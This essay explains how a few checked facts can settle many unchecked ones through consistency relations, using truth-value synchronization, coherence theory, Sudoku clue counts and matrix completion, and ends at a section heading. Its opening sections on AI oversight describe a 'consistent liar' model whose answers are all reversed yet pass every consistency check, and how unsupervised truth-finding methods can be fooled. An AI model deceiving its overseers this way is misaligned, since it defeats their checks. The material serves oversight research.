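# Extending a Few Verified Facts Through Consistency Constraints

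## Verified facts, relations and what they leave open

A few checked facts can settle many unchecked ones if known relations connect them. A surveyor who knows the height of one hill, and how far each hill stands above or below the next, can work out the height of every hill in the range. Surveyors, mathematicians, search engineers and philosophers have worked on versions of this idea. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people can check only a few of the answers they get from systems that know more than they do.

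The wider problem is how to supervise an AI system that may be better at a task than its supervisors, which AI researchers call scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) warns that people may lose the ability to verify a model's outputs efficiently as tasks grow more complex. Some researchers try to limit the human effort required. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for instance, describes protocols that need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), though, no frontier AI lab has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

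If a system gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of a dry day, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the weather. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing superhuman models this way, because people can catch decisions that break logical rules even when they can't judge whether a decision is correct. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a system can pass the checks and still make any number of errors.

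Jan Leike, writing as a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, built a larger argument on such checks in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. A model's answer to a big task should agree with its answers to the parts. Its answers should also be consistent when the same question is asked in different ways, especially if it cannot carry information between questionings. Its claims should obey logic and probability and fit what researchers understand of its inner workings. A model that passes all of this, Leike wrote, "either tells us the truth or is an incredibly consistent liar". Lying consistently takes more skill with each added check, so enough checks should make it too hard for even the best existing models.

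How much skill consistent lying takes depends on the checks. For some sets of checks it takes none.

### One thousand statements

Suppose nobody knows which of 1,000 statements are true and which are false, but people have a list of *relations*, meaning statements that link two or more facts. Each relation here is either "these two have the same truth value" or "these two have opposite truth values". An *assignment* gives a truth value to every statement. Without the relations, there are 2^1000 possible assignments, a number with 302 digits.

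Suppose the relations contain no contradiction and connect all the statements, so that a path of relations leads from any statement to any other. If statement 1 is true, each relation that touches it fixes the value of a neighbour, each neighbour fixes the values of its own neighbours, and so on until all 1,000 statements have a value. This process is called *propagation*. If statement 1 is false, every value is reversed. No other assignment fits the relations, so they reduce 2^1000 possibilities to two.

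The relations cannot narrow the two remaining assignments to one. "Same" holds whether both statements are true or both are false, and "opposite" holds whichever of the two is true, so reversing every truth value never breaks a relation. The two assignments make up the *remaining freedom*, which is the set of assignments that satisfy every relation. To choose between them, someone has to use an *anchor*, a fact checked independently of the others and used to determine the rest. Here one anchor is enough, and it can be any of the 1,000 statements.

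The reversed assignment is Leike's consistent liar, a system that answers every question backwards. It passes every "same" and "opposite" check and needs no more skill than an honest system with the same knowledge, but a human can expose it by checking one answer.

Mathematicians call this example synchronization over Z2, the group with two elements. Cucuringu (2015), in *Synchronization over Z2 and community detection in multiplex signed networks with constraints*, writes the two truth values as +1 and −1, and each relation as the product of the two values it links. He applied the method to roll-call votes in the US Congress from 1927 to 2009, where similar voting records are noisy evidence that two senators belong to the same party. The calculation recovers the two camps only up to a global change of sign, so identifying the Democratic camp still requires knowing one senator's party.

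If the statements fall into several groups with no relation between them, each group has two possible assignments and needs its own anchor. With k groups, there are 2^k possible assignments overall, and k anchors are necessary. Ten groups, for example, have 1,024 possible assignments, and ten checks inside one group do not determine the assignment in any of the other nine.

The number of groups depends on which statements the relations link. If the relations are well placed, 999 can connect 1,000 statements, but if they are placed at random, many more are usually needed. *Nonconvex landscapes for Z2 synchronization and graph clustering are benign* (2024) gives the standard threshold for a random network of n points, which becomes connected when each possible link is present with a probability of about (log n)/n. For 1,000 statements, that is roughly 3,450 relations. With 2,000 random relations,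 about 18 statements on average would have no relation, and each would need its own check.

In an extreme case that has mattered in AI research, the 1,000 statements are 500 claims and their negations, and the only relations link each claim to its own negation. That makes 500 groups, 2^500 assignments and 500 anchors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a language model's internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite values, hoping that truth would be one of the few things to fit. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no labelling of the questions can satisfy that requirement perfectly. They also added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and found that such methods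 often sorted the reviews by the added word and ignored whether the review was favourable.

Other kinds of relation can break the symmetry. "A and B cannot both be true" may fail when true and false are swapped, because A and B may both be false. Burns and colleagues point out that such a relation could, in principle, identify the true side without any check. If two statements lie on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the joint statement "both are true" is also false, and the side containing it is the false side. In their experiments, however, they scored both ways of labeling the sides and kept the more accurate one, which requires known answers.

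### What errors do

Everything so far assumed that the anchor and the relations were right. If someone checks a false statement, mistakenly records it as true, and uses it as the anchor, propagation gets all 1,000 statements wrong. No relation breaks, because the result is the correct assignment with every truth value reversed, which is also consistent.

Only more anchors can reveal that an anchor is wrong. A second anchor in the same group will conflict with the first if exactly one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. A third allows a majority vote. If each anchor is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 85.74% and exactly two with probability 13.54%, so the majority is right 99.3% of the time. The advantage of three anchors over one grows with the number of groups. Ten groups are all right about 60% of the time with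 one anchor each, and about 93% of the time with three. These figures depend on the errors being independent, and three anchors checked against the same faulty textbook are no more reliable than one.

The two extra anchors are an example of *redundancy*, meaning relations or anchors beyond the number needed to determine the answer. They add no new answers, but they make it possible to notice a mistake.

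Relations need redundancy too. Suppose the 1,000 statements form a chain, each related only to the next, with a correct anchor at the first. If the relation between statements 400 and 401 is wrong, the first 400 values are right and the other 600 are all wrong, and again nothing conflicts. Cucuringu gives this spread of error from a single bad relation as the reason plain propagation fails on noisy data.

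Small error rates add up quickly along such a row. If each relation is wrong with probability e, independently, the value d steps from the anchor is right with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2e)^d). With relations that are 99% reliable, this probability is 91% after ten steps, 68% after fifty and 57% after a hundred. So one anchor fixes 1,000 statements only if the relations are very nearly perfect or no statement lies far from the anchor.

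Relations can be checked against one another when they form a *loop*, a chain that returns to the statement it started from. Suppose A is the same as B, B is the same as C, and A is the opposite of C. These relations can't all hold, and we can tell this without knowing whether A is true. In a loop of any length, the number of "opposite" relations must be even. One wrong relation makes the number odd, but a second makes it even again, so both errors go unnoticed. A failed loop also doesn't show by itself which relation is wrong. Overlapping loops help with this. If two loops fail and share one relation, that relation is the first one to suspect. In a connected group of 1,000 statements, every relation beyond the 999th adds one independent loop, so 1,200 relations provide 201.

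When a loop fails, the outcome depends on how strictly people treat the relations. An assignment may never break *hard constraints*, so if all the relations are hard, one contradiction leaves no acceptable assignment. *Soft constraints* may be broken for a penalty, and the best assignment has the lowest total penalty. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence using soft constraints. Some pairs of propositions fit together, so that one should accept both or reject both, while others conflict, so that one should accept exactly one. Each pair has a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected propositions satisfies the pairs with the greatest total weight.

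Propagation through consistent relations is quick, but a soft method has to search for the best division of the propositions into accepted and rejected. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also showed that a known approximation method is guaranteed to reach about 88% of the best possible weight. Checking every division of 100 propositions would mean checking more than 10^30 of them. Soft methods can also give wrong answers when the relations are wrong. If three relations of equal weight tie a statement to the rest and two of them are wrong, the assignment with the highest weight can violate the correct relation and get the statement wrong. Soft methods also share a limit with hard ones, which is that they can't rule out a complete reversal, since swapping "accepted" and "rejected" throughout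 leaves the total weight unchanged.

### Multiplying anchors or replacing them

*Coherence*, in ordinary terms, is how well a set of statements fits together, whether or not the statements are true. People make two different claims about it. One is that coherence makes anchors more useful, because the relations between facts let us use a few checked facts to check many more. The other is that coherence can replace anchors, so that a set of answers that fits together well enough needs no outside check.

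In the 1,000-statement example, the multiplying claim holds if the relations are good, and the replacing claim fails by symmetry. But the example is an unusually hard test of the replacing claim because it gives no reason to favour either assignment in advance, whereas real evidence usually does.

Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a long dispute over whether agreement can support claims that have no credibility of their own. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, but only if each witness has at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none, because independent agreement would itself call for the explanation that they are telling the truth.

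Probability theory supports Lewis. If a witness has no credibility, the report is as likely when the story is false as when it is true, so hearing it multiplies the odds by one. The factors of independent reports multiply together, so any number of such reports still leaves the odds unchanged. If each witness is instead three times as likely to tell the story when it is true as when it is false, ten independent witnesses who agree multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. This raises the probability of a story from one in a thousand to about 98%. On this account, coherence can greatly amplify credibility but cannot create it. Olsson notes that Michael Huemer, who had published an early version of the proof, later rejected its definitions of independence and of having no credibility, and showed that BonJour's position is at least consistent under other definitions. Olsson also notes Ted Poston's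 argument that the result is a product of the probabilistic framework and need not hold for theories that measure coherence by explanation.

The replacing claim has reappeared in machine learning, in a form that Lewis might have accepted. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain how language models can improve their accuracy without outside feedback. It argues that the supervision comes from what the model absorbed from its original training data. On this account, the model's answers, like Lewis's witnesses, start with some credibility, which coherence amplifies. But they may well not be independent, since they all come from the same training, and a misconception common in the data can produce many answers that support one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava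 and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on data in which another feature, such as political leaning, stood out more than truth. None performed reliably, and adding checked answers to easier questions helped only in part.

Leike did not rely on coherence alone either. His list includes agreement with copies of the model trained on human labels, which brings in checked facts from outside. He called it a "leap of faith" to trust a model's generalization on questions that nobody can check, and thought that extremely expensive evaluations might still be possible in some rare cases. Those cases would supply the verified facts, and whether they are enough depends on the relations around them. The same questions apply in any field that extends a few facts to many: how many verified facts the method needs, what a wrong verified fact does to the rest, what a wrong relation does, and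 whether anyone would notice it.

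## Sudoku: how few clues fix a whole grid

Sudoku is a good first case because its relations are certain. The grid has 81 cells in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes, and every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The clues are the anchors. The relations are between pairs of cells in the same row, column or box, which must hold different digits, and there are 810 such pairs. If a cell had only two possible values, as in the example of the 1,000 statements, knowing one cell in a pair would give us the other. With nine possible values, it rules out only one digit, so a solver has to combine many relations to fill a single cell.

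### Elimination and guessing

A solver can start by listing the candidates for every empty cell, which are the digits it might still hold. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) applies this to a hard puzzle with 17 clues, with rows labelled A to I and columns 1 to 9. The candidates for cell G2 are 8 and 9, because row G already contains 3, 6 and 7, the box around G2 contains 1, 4 and 5, and column 2 contains 2.

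Two rules then fill cells. If a cell has only one candidate left, that digit is its value. If a digit has only one possible place left in a row, column or box, it goes there. In the middle box at the bottom of this puzzle, the digit 1 can't go in row I or column 5, which already have a 1. Clues occupy three of the four remaining cells, so the 1 goes in H6. Every other empty cell in column 6 now loses 1 from its list, and A6, for example, drops from four candidates to three. In this process, called propagation by elimination, each new value shortens other lists, which may force another value.

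On an easy puzzle with 32 clues, the two rules fill the whole grid. On the hard one, they fill only three cells, leaving 61 empty. Norvig's program then guesses. It picks a cell with the fewest candidates, because a guess among fewer digits is more likely to be right, then enters one candidate and propagates the consequences. If some cell ends up with no candidates, or some digit has no cell left where it can go, the guess was wrong, and the program goes back and tries the next digit, a method called backtracking. The lists for the 61 cells allowed about 4.6 × 10^38 combinations, but the program had to check only 25 possibilities, because rejecting one guess rejects every combination that contains it.

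### Clues can determine a grid that propagation can't find

Clues can determine a grid that simple propagation can't find. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, tested 32,000 puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and the two rules alone completed 29,658 of them (93%). That rate is inflated because the collection has 500 puzzles at every clue count from 17 to 80, so many of the grids start nearly full. Williams also took 64 puzzles from a collection of very hard ones, with 21 to 26 clues each. Their clues determine all 81 cells, but the two rules can't fill a single empty cell in any of them. Some 17-clue puzzles, meanwhile, need only the two rules, so the number of clues is a poor guide to how far propagation will get.

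When the two rules complete a grid, that solution is the only one, since no step involved a choice. A solution found by guessing may not be unique. Norvig's program stops at the first solution it finds, and the slowest of a million random puzzles, which took it 189 seconds, had several. Its clues included no 1s or 7s, so swapping all the 1s and 7s in any solution gives another. To prove a solution unique, a solver has to rule out every alternative. Using one mathematical formulation of the puzzle, Williams found that this typically took about 1.6 times as many steps as finding the solution, among the roughly 1,900 puzzles where both tasks took measurable search.

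### Why 16 clues are never enough

Puzzle collectors had found tens of thousands of 17-clue puzzles with a single solution, but none with 16 clues. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, proved by exhaustive computer search that none exists.

There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 completed grids, or about 6.67 × 10^21. Many are versions of one another, made by relabelling the digits, rotating the grid or swapping two rows that run through the same boxes, and these changes don't affect how many clues a grid needs. Ed Russell and Frazer Jarvis counted 5,472,730,538 essentially different grids in 2006, so searching one representative of each was enough. But a single grid has about 3.4 × 10^16 sets of 16 cells, far too many to test one by one.

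The search relied on *unavoidable sets*, groups of cells whose contents can be rearranged to give another valid grid. In one grid that McGuire and colleagues show, the first row has a 9 in column 1 and a 5 in column 5, and the second row has a 5 in column 1 and a 9 in column 5. If we swap the 5s and 9s in these four cells, every row, column and box still contains each digit once. A puzzle with no clue in these four cells therefore has at least two solutions, even if it gives the other 77 cells.

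So the clues must include at least one cell from every unavoidable set. This is also enough to guarantee a unique solution. If a puzzle had a second solution, the cells where the two solutions differ would form an unavoidable set containing no clues, because both solutions agree with the clues.

For each grid, the program found the unavoidable sets of up to twelve cells, typically about 360 of them. It then listed every choice of 16 cells that included a cell from each set, and ran each choice through a Sudoku solver to look for a second solution. Using sets with no cell in common saved the most time. If 15 chosen cells include no cell from two such sets, no sixteenth cell can be in both, so the program can abandon that branch. The average grid took 3.6 seconds, and the whole search took about 7.1 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) between January and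 December 2011.

Because the proof is a computation, it depends on the program being correct. Overlooking an unavoidable set would not invalidate the result, since the program would only pass more candidates to the solver. Treating an ordinary set as unavoidable could make the program miss a real puzzle, so it checked that every set it found was unavoidable. McGuire and colleagues also ran a version that searched for 17-clue puzzles on every grid known to contain one, and it found all the known puzzles.

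A second exhaustive search, by the Taiwanese volunteer computing project sudoku@vtaiwan (2013), also reported finding no 16-clue puzzle, after about 3,300 core-years of work on computers contributed by 4,378 participants. The two searches weren't fully independent. In *Solving the Minimum Sudoku Problem*, Lin and Wu (2010) describe building their faster algorithm into McGuire's earlier program. McGuire's team had since rewritten that program from scratch, so the searches shared a strategy and some origins but ran substantially different code.

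### Choosing cells with and without the answer

Seventeen clues are enough for some grids only because the puzzle-setter chooses their positions after seeing the answer. Suppose instead that people must choose which cells to check before they know anything about the grid, and that the results must identify any possible grid. Each checked cell shows one of nine digits, so n cells can show at most 9^n different patterns. If two grids gave the same pattern, the checks couldn't tell them apart, so there must be at least as many patterns as grids. 9^22 is about 9.8 × 10^20, less than a sixth of the number of grids, so they must check at least 23 cells. With 17 positions fixed in advance, at most one grid in 400,000 could have a pattern that no other grid shares. A similar count, of degrees of freedom, gives a minimum for tables of numbers such as film ratings.

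Unavoidable sets raise the lower bound from 23 to 27. Two rows that run through the same boxes and two columns that run through different ones cross in four cells. In some valid grid, those cells allow a swap like the one with the 5s and 9s, so the fixed positions must include a cell from every such rectangle. Suppose they include only eight of the 27 cells in the top three rows. The 19 unchecked cells lie in nine columns, so they form at least eleven pairs in which both cells share a column. There are only three ways to pick two of the three rows, so some two rows contain at least four of those pairs. Four columns can't all run through one box, so two of them run through different boxes and complete an unchecked rectangle. Each band of three rows therefore needs at least nine checked cells, and the whole grid needs at least 27.

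These bounds don't apply to the puzzle-setter, because both the positions and the digits of the clues carry information. There are about 2 × 10^33 ways to choose 17 cells and put a digit in each, far more than the number of grids. Even so, few grids have a 17-clue puzzle. McGuire and colleagues knew of 46,294 essentially different grids with one, about one in 118,000, and their search of a random sample suggested that the list was nearly complete. In *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, Eppstein and Zhang (2026) construct about 2.5 × 10^15 grids that need at least 18 clues. Each grid consists of nine interlocking groups of nine cells, with three digits in each group. A single clue in a group leaves the other two digits free to swap, so each group needs at least two clues, which makes 18 in all. A setter who knows the completed grid never needs more than 21 clues.

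Unlike a puzzle-setter, someone who checks facts to learn an unknown answer can't see the finished grid when choosing cells. They can do better than a list fixed in advance by using earlier results to choose each cell, but the counting bound still applies. However they choose, n checks have at most 9^n possible sequences of results, so some grids will take at least 23 checks, and the average over all grids can't fall below 22.8. They can still avoid checking cells that propagation has already filled.

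### False clues

A puzzle is *minimal* if it has exactly one solution and removing any clue would allow another. Every 17-clue puzzle with one solution is minimal, because 16 clues are never enough, but some minimal puzzles have as many as 40. In a minimal puzzle, any clue can be replaced with at least one false value that still allows a complete, valid grid, which will be wrong.

To see why, suppose one of the clues is a 9 and we remove it. Because the puzzle is minimal, the remaining clues allow a second grid. That grid must have a different digit in the cell, say 5, because with a 9 there it would also have solved the original puzzle. If whoever checked the cell had recorded a 5 by mistake, the second grid would fit that clue, all the other clues and every rule of Sudoku, so nothing would reveal the error. The same argument works for every clue.

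Some of the other seven digits may lead to a contradiction, which would reveal the error. Even if the error goes unnoticed, the wrong grid may differ from the right one in only a few cells, whereas a false anchor in the 1,000-statement example reversed everything. Williams proves that two different valid grids always differ in at least four cells.

Spare clues can turn a false clue into a contradiction. The number of errors they are sure to expose depends on what Williams calls the clue-deletion margin, the smallest number of clues whose removal allows a second solution. A minimal puzzle has a margin of one. If a puzzle has a margin of three, any wrong grid disagrees with at least three of the true clues, because removing the clues it disagrees with would make it a solution. When one or two clues are false, a wrong grid can't fit all the given clues, since it would then disagree with only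 one or two of the true ones. The true grid doesn't fit the false clues either, so the puzzle has no solution, although a solver may need a long search to reach the contradiction.

A margin of three is also enough to correct a single false clue. The true grid conflicts with one recorded clue, while every other grid conflicts with at least two, so the grid with the fewest conflicts is the right one. With a margin of two, a single false clue always causes a contradiction, but it can't always be corrected, because a wrong grid may also conflict with only one clue.

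The margin depends on where the spare clues are. It equals the number of clues in the unavoidable set that has the fewest, and a new clue raises it by at most one. In the grid with the swappable 5s and 9s, a puzzle could give all 77 cells outside the swap and the 9 in the top left corner. Those 78 clues leave one solution, but the margin is still one. If someone records the corner as 5, the other three cells fill in without conflict, and all four are wrong. A 79th clue in any of those three cells would expose the mistake.

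The rules of Sudoku are true by definition, but a solver can still add a false one. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the main diagonal must also contain every digit once, and applies this rule to a puzzle that has a single solution. If the solution obeys the extra rule, the answer doesn't change. If it doesn't, no grid fits, so the solver can tell that something is wrong but not whether the fault is in a clue or a rule. If the puzzle has too few clues and several solutions, the false rule can eliminate the true grid and leave exactly one wrong grid, which the solver could easily mistake for the answer.

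## Film ratings: filling in a table from a small share of its entries

In 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its customers' ratings. It released a table of past ratings, with a row for each customer and a column for each film. *Dissecting the Netflix Dataset* (2006) gives its size as 480,189 customers, 17,770 films and 100,480,507 ratings, which fill about 1.2% of the 8.5 billion cells. Predicting the other 98.8% is a case of *matrix completion*, the problem of filling in a table of numbers (a matrix) from some of its entries.

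The known ratings are the anchors, and an assumption about taste extends them to the rest of the table. Unlike the rules of Sudoku, this assumption could be false. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) cites the common belief that only a few factors contribute to anyone's preferences. If so, the table has low *rank*. The rank is the smallest number of basic patterns that can be mixed, in different amounts, to produce every row. If people differed only in how much they like action and romance, the table would have rank 2.

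### Five cells that determine nine

In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single pattern. Suppose three people give three films marks out of ten, and we know five of the marks:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | ? | ? |
| Cara | 1 | ? | ? |

Ben's mark for film A is one and a half times Ann's, so his other marks must be 6 and 9. Cara's is half of Ann's, so her other marks must be 2 and 3. This works only because the marks aren't zero. If Ann had given film A a 0, there would be no ratio to use.

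The five cells also have to be in the right places. Suppose we knew the four marks that Ann and Ben gave films A and B, plus Cara's mark for film C. Any three of the four marks determine the fourth, so the fourth adds no information, and no known mark connects Cara or film C to the other people and films. If we double Cara's row and halve film C's column, the table still has rank 1 and all five known marks stay the same.

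Singer and Cucuringu (2009), in *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory*, draw each row and column as a point, and each known cell as a link between its row and its column. For a rank-1 table, the smallest sets of known cells that determine the rest are those whose links connect all the points without forming a loop. A 3×3 table has six points, so it needs five known cells.

A sixth known cell closes a loop, so it can be used as a check. Cara's mark for film C should be 3. If she gives it a 5, either a mark is wrong or the table doesn't have rank 1. This check involves only the marks that Ann and Cara gave films A and C, so it wouldn't detect an error in Ann's mark for film B.

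With only five known cells, there is no way to detect an error. Any five non-zero numbers in those places extend to a table of rank 1, even if the marks are wrong or these people's tastes don't follow a single pattern. The effect of an error depends on where it is. If someone wrongly records Ann's mark for film A as 4, all four inferred marks come out at half their true value. If someone wrongly records her mark for film B as 5, only the two inferred marks for film B are wrong.

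### How many cells, and which ones

To describe an n×n table of rank r, we can list r rows in full, which takes rn numbers. Each of the other n − r rows is a mixture of those, so it takes only r more numbers. The total, rn + r(n − r) or r(2n − r), is called the table's degrees of freedom. It is 5 for a 3×3 table of rank 1, and 19,900 for a 1,000×1,000 table of rank 10, which has a million cells. With fewer known cells than this, infinitely many tables of the same rank can fit them, wherever the cells are.

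Specifying a table with m rows, n columns and rank r takes r(m + n − r) numbers. If the Netflix table had rank 10, that would be about 5 million numbers, a twentieth of the number of ratings Netflix released.

Having enough known entries doesn't guarantee a unique completion. According to *The Determinantal Matroid* (2025), a unique completion of an m × n table of rank r requires r(m + n − r) independent known entries, with at least r in every row and column. Even a table with only a few gaps can have more than one completion. Singer and Cucuringu show this with a symmetric table of rank 2 whose rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 5, 8) and (3, 8, 13). If we hide the 13, only 13 fits. If we hide both 3s and know that they are equal, they could be 3 or 3.4. If we hide the 5 and the 13, there are infinitely many solutions.

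Singer and Cucuringu's method for telling these cases apart comes from rigidity theory, the study of whether a framework of bars and joints can flex. Each known cell acts as a bar. Their program generates a random table of the right rank and calculates whether its entries could shift slightly while the known cells stay fixed. If they can't, the number of solutions is finite, and a further calculation tests whether there is only one.

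A made-up table is enough because, as *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) reports, whether the known cells determine a missing one depends, with probability one, only on the cells' positions. So if the rank is known, people can test a plan for which facts to check before checking any. For higher ranks, it is harder to find a simple description of the good patterns like the one for rank 1. Singer and Cucuringu thought an exact description for rank 3 and above was unattainable, and *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I* (2025) still describes the closest earlier characterization as relatively limited.

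### Cells in random places

Most of the theory assumes that the known cells fall at random, which raises the number needed. In a 1,000×1,000 table of rank 1, 1,999 well-placed cells are enough. If 1,999 cells fall at random, about 270 rows and columns will contain none of them, and no method can recover a row or column that has no known cells. It takes about 7,600 random cells to bring the expected number of empty rows and columns down to one. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone who buys random cards to complete a set spends most of the money on the last few. In general, the number of known cells in an n×n table has to grow like n log n rather than n.

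For higher ranks the requirement can be r times as large. Suppose 1,000 customers fall into ten groups of 100, and each group has its own 100 films and gives every other film a zero. A cell reveals something about a customer only if it falls among their group's 100 films, and a random cell in the customer's row has a one in ten chance of doing so. Candès and Tao (2009) used tables like this in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* to show that no method can reliably recover every table of rank r from fewer than about nr log n random cells. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, that is roughly 69,000 cells, or three and a half times the degrees of freedom.

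### Finding the table

Even if only one low-rank table fits the known cells, it can be hard to find. Searching directly for the table of lowest rank is NP-hard, and Candès and Tao consider it impractical once n reaches about 10. Candès and Recht instead studied choosing the table with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those that agree with the known cells. Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables whose patterns are at right angles to one another, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a convex problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, which lets a computer solve the problem efficiently.

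If three cells of a 2×2 table are known and all equal 1, the fourth must also be 1 for the table to have rank 1. Minimizing the nuclear norm gives this answer, since filling in a 1 gives a norm of 2, compared with 2.24 for a 0 and 3 for a 2. The method fails when the known cells are 1, 2 and 2, with the 1 diagonally opposite the gap. The rank-1 answer is then 4, which gives a nuclear norm of 5, but filling in a 1 gives a norm of 4, so the method picks a table of rank 2.

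Such failures become rare in large tables if the information is spread out. A table with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, but someone who sees a random 90% of it has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros. Candès and Recht excluded such tables by requiring *incoherence*, which is unrelated to the coherence of beliefs and means that a parameter μ is small. Each row has a share between 0 and 1 in the r patterns, and the shares of all n rows add up to r. The parameter μ is the largest share divided by the average share, calculated separately for rows and columns, using the larger result. It is 1 if the information is perfectly even and n/r if some row or column has a pattern to itself.

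Candès and Recht proved that minimizing the nuclear norm very probably recovers every cell if the table is incoherent in this sense, the entries of a related matrix built from its patterns are not too large, and the known cells are exact and fall uniformly at random. For low ranks, a constant times μn^1.2 r log n known cells are enough. Candès and Tao reduced the dependence on n to n(log n)^6, but they needed a stricter condition, strong incoherence. In *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009), Recht returned to the weaker assumptions, cut the logarithmic factor to (log n)², and gave an explicit constant, 32.

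Recht called this constant small, but the bound is still far too large for most tables. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, the bound is 37 million known cells even if the table is perfectly even, and the table has only a million cells. With the same r, the bound drops below the size of the table only when there are about 95,000 rows and 95,000 columns.

*Optimal Matrix Completion* (Hariri, 2026) removed the last unnecessary logarithm. It showed that minimizing the nuclear norm works from a constant times μrn log n random cells, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Balcan and colleagues had earlier stated a bound of the same order for uniqueness but withdrew it because of a problem in the proof. Hariri, who worked with help from several AI models, verified the new result in the proof checker Lean. The constant in the bound is 2^38, or about 275 billion, so the guarantee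 covers only tables with more than eight trillion rows and columns. The theorems establish how the number of cells needed grows with the size of the table, but finding that number for a table of ordinary size takes experiments.

### Wrong entries

Real ratings are noisy, since the same person might give a film three stars one day and four the next. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, proved that when a table could be recovered exactly from noiseless entries, small errors in the known entries cause at most a proportional error in the completed table.

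They also ran experiments on random tables of rank 2. They gave the program 20% of the cells, after adding an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The typical error per cell in the completed table was 0.99 for a 100×100 table and 0.24 for a 1,000×1,000 one, so in the larger table the program's estimates were much closer to the truth than the entries it started from. Much of this is due to redundancy. The known cells number five times the degrees of freedom in the small table and fifty times in the large one, so more of the errors cancel out in the large one. Someone who knew the true patterns in advance could have reached about 0.14 for the large table. The proven bound for that table is about 190 per cell, again far above the error in the experiment.

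Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) note in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that one grossly wrong entry can throw the standard method, which fits the closest low-rank table, arbitrarily far off. They proposed splitting the recorded table into a low-rank table and a table of corrections that is mostly zeros. Their program minimizes the nuclear norm of the low-rank table plus a penalty for the total size of the corrections, so the anchors become soft constraints.

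They proved that this very probably recovers an incoherent table exactly if the rank isn't too high and the wrong entries fall at random and make up less than some fixed share of the table. The errors can be any size, and the program doesn't need to know which entries are wrong. It also works when only 10% of the cells are visible and a small enough share of those are wrong. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to tables with both small noise and gross errors.

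The random placement of errors matters here too. A thousand scattered typing errors may do less harm than tampering with every rating of one film, because the false column can fit the other patterns perfectly, and then no method can recover the true one.

### Testing the assumption

All of these results assume low rank. The usual way to test this assumption is to hide some known entries, complete the table from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden values. Netflix judged its contest this way, using ratings it had withheld. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos received the prize in September 2009 for beating Netflix's own predictions by 10%.

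Held-out entries can also help choose the rank, which is the number of patterns allowed. Adding patterns never worsens the fit to the visible cells, but past some point the extra patterns fit noise and the predictions for hidden cells get worse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies this to a public table of AI models' scores on benchmarks. The error on hidden scores was lowest at rank 2, and two patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the largest blocks with no gaps. A developer might therefore run a few benchmarks on a new model and infer its other scores.

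Hiding scattered scores is a fairly easy test of that plan, because the program still has most of each model's results. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a harder test. It sets aside a tenth of the models at a time, reveals between one and fifteen scores for each, and has a program called MatrixFormer predict the rest. Even this test can't cover a new model unlike any in the table. Candès and Plan point out that if a row has no relationship to the other rows, recovering it requires seeing essentially all of its entries.

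Held-out entries can also mislead when ratings are not missing at random. People mostly rate films they chose to watch because they expected to enjoy them. A film that a few people love and most would hate may therefore have only high ratings. The program will then predict high ratings for everyone, and the held-out entries will seem to confirm this because they come from the same enthusiasts. Standard guarantees assume that every cell is equally likely to be known, whatever its value. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes how recommender systems violate this assumption, since both the users' tastes and the system's guesses about them influence which cells get filled. Methods that model why entries are missing often do better.

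Uneven sampling can increase the number of known cells needed, even when it has nothing to do with the values. *Generalization Bounds for Semi-supervised Matrix Completion with Distributional Side Information* (2025) compares the known bounds for approximate recovery. Leaving out logarithms, about nr cells are enough if they fall evenly across rows and columns, but the bound rises to n^1.5 √r if they can follow any distribution. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 100,000 cells instead of 10,000. These bounds also limit only the average error on cells drawn in the same way as the known ones, so they guarantee little about predictions for films that people avoid. Testing those predictions would require picking cells at random and paying customers to watch the films.

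## The mapping of Britain: positions computed from a few fixed points

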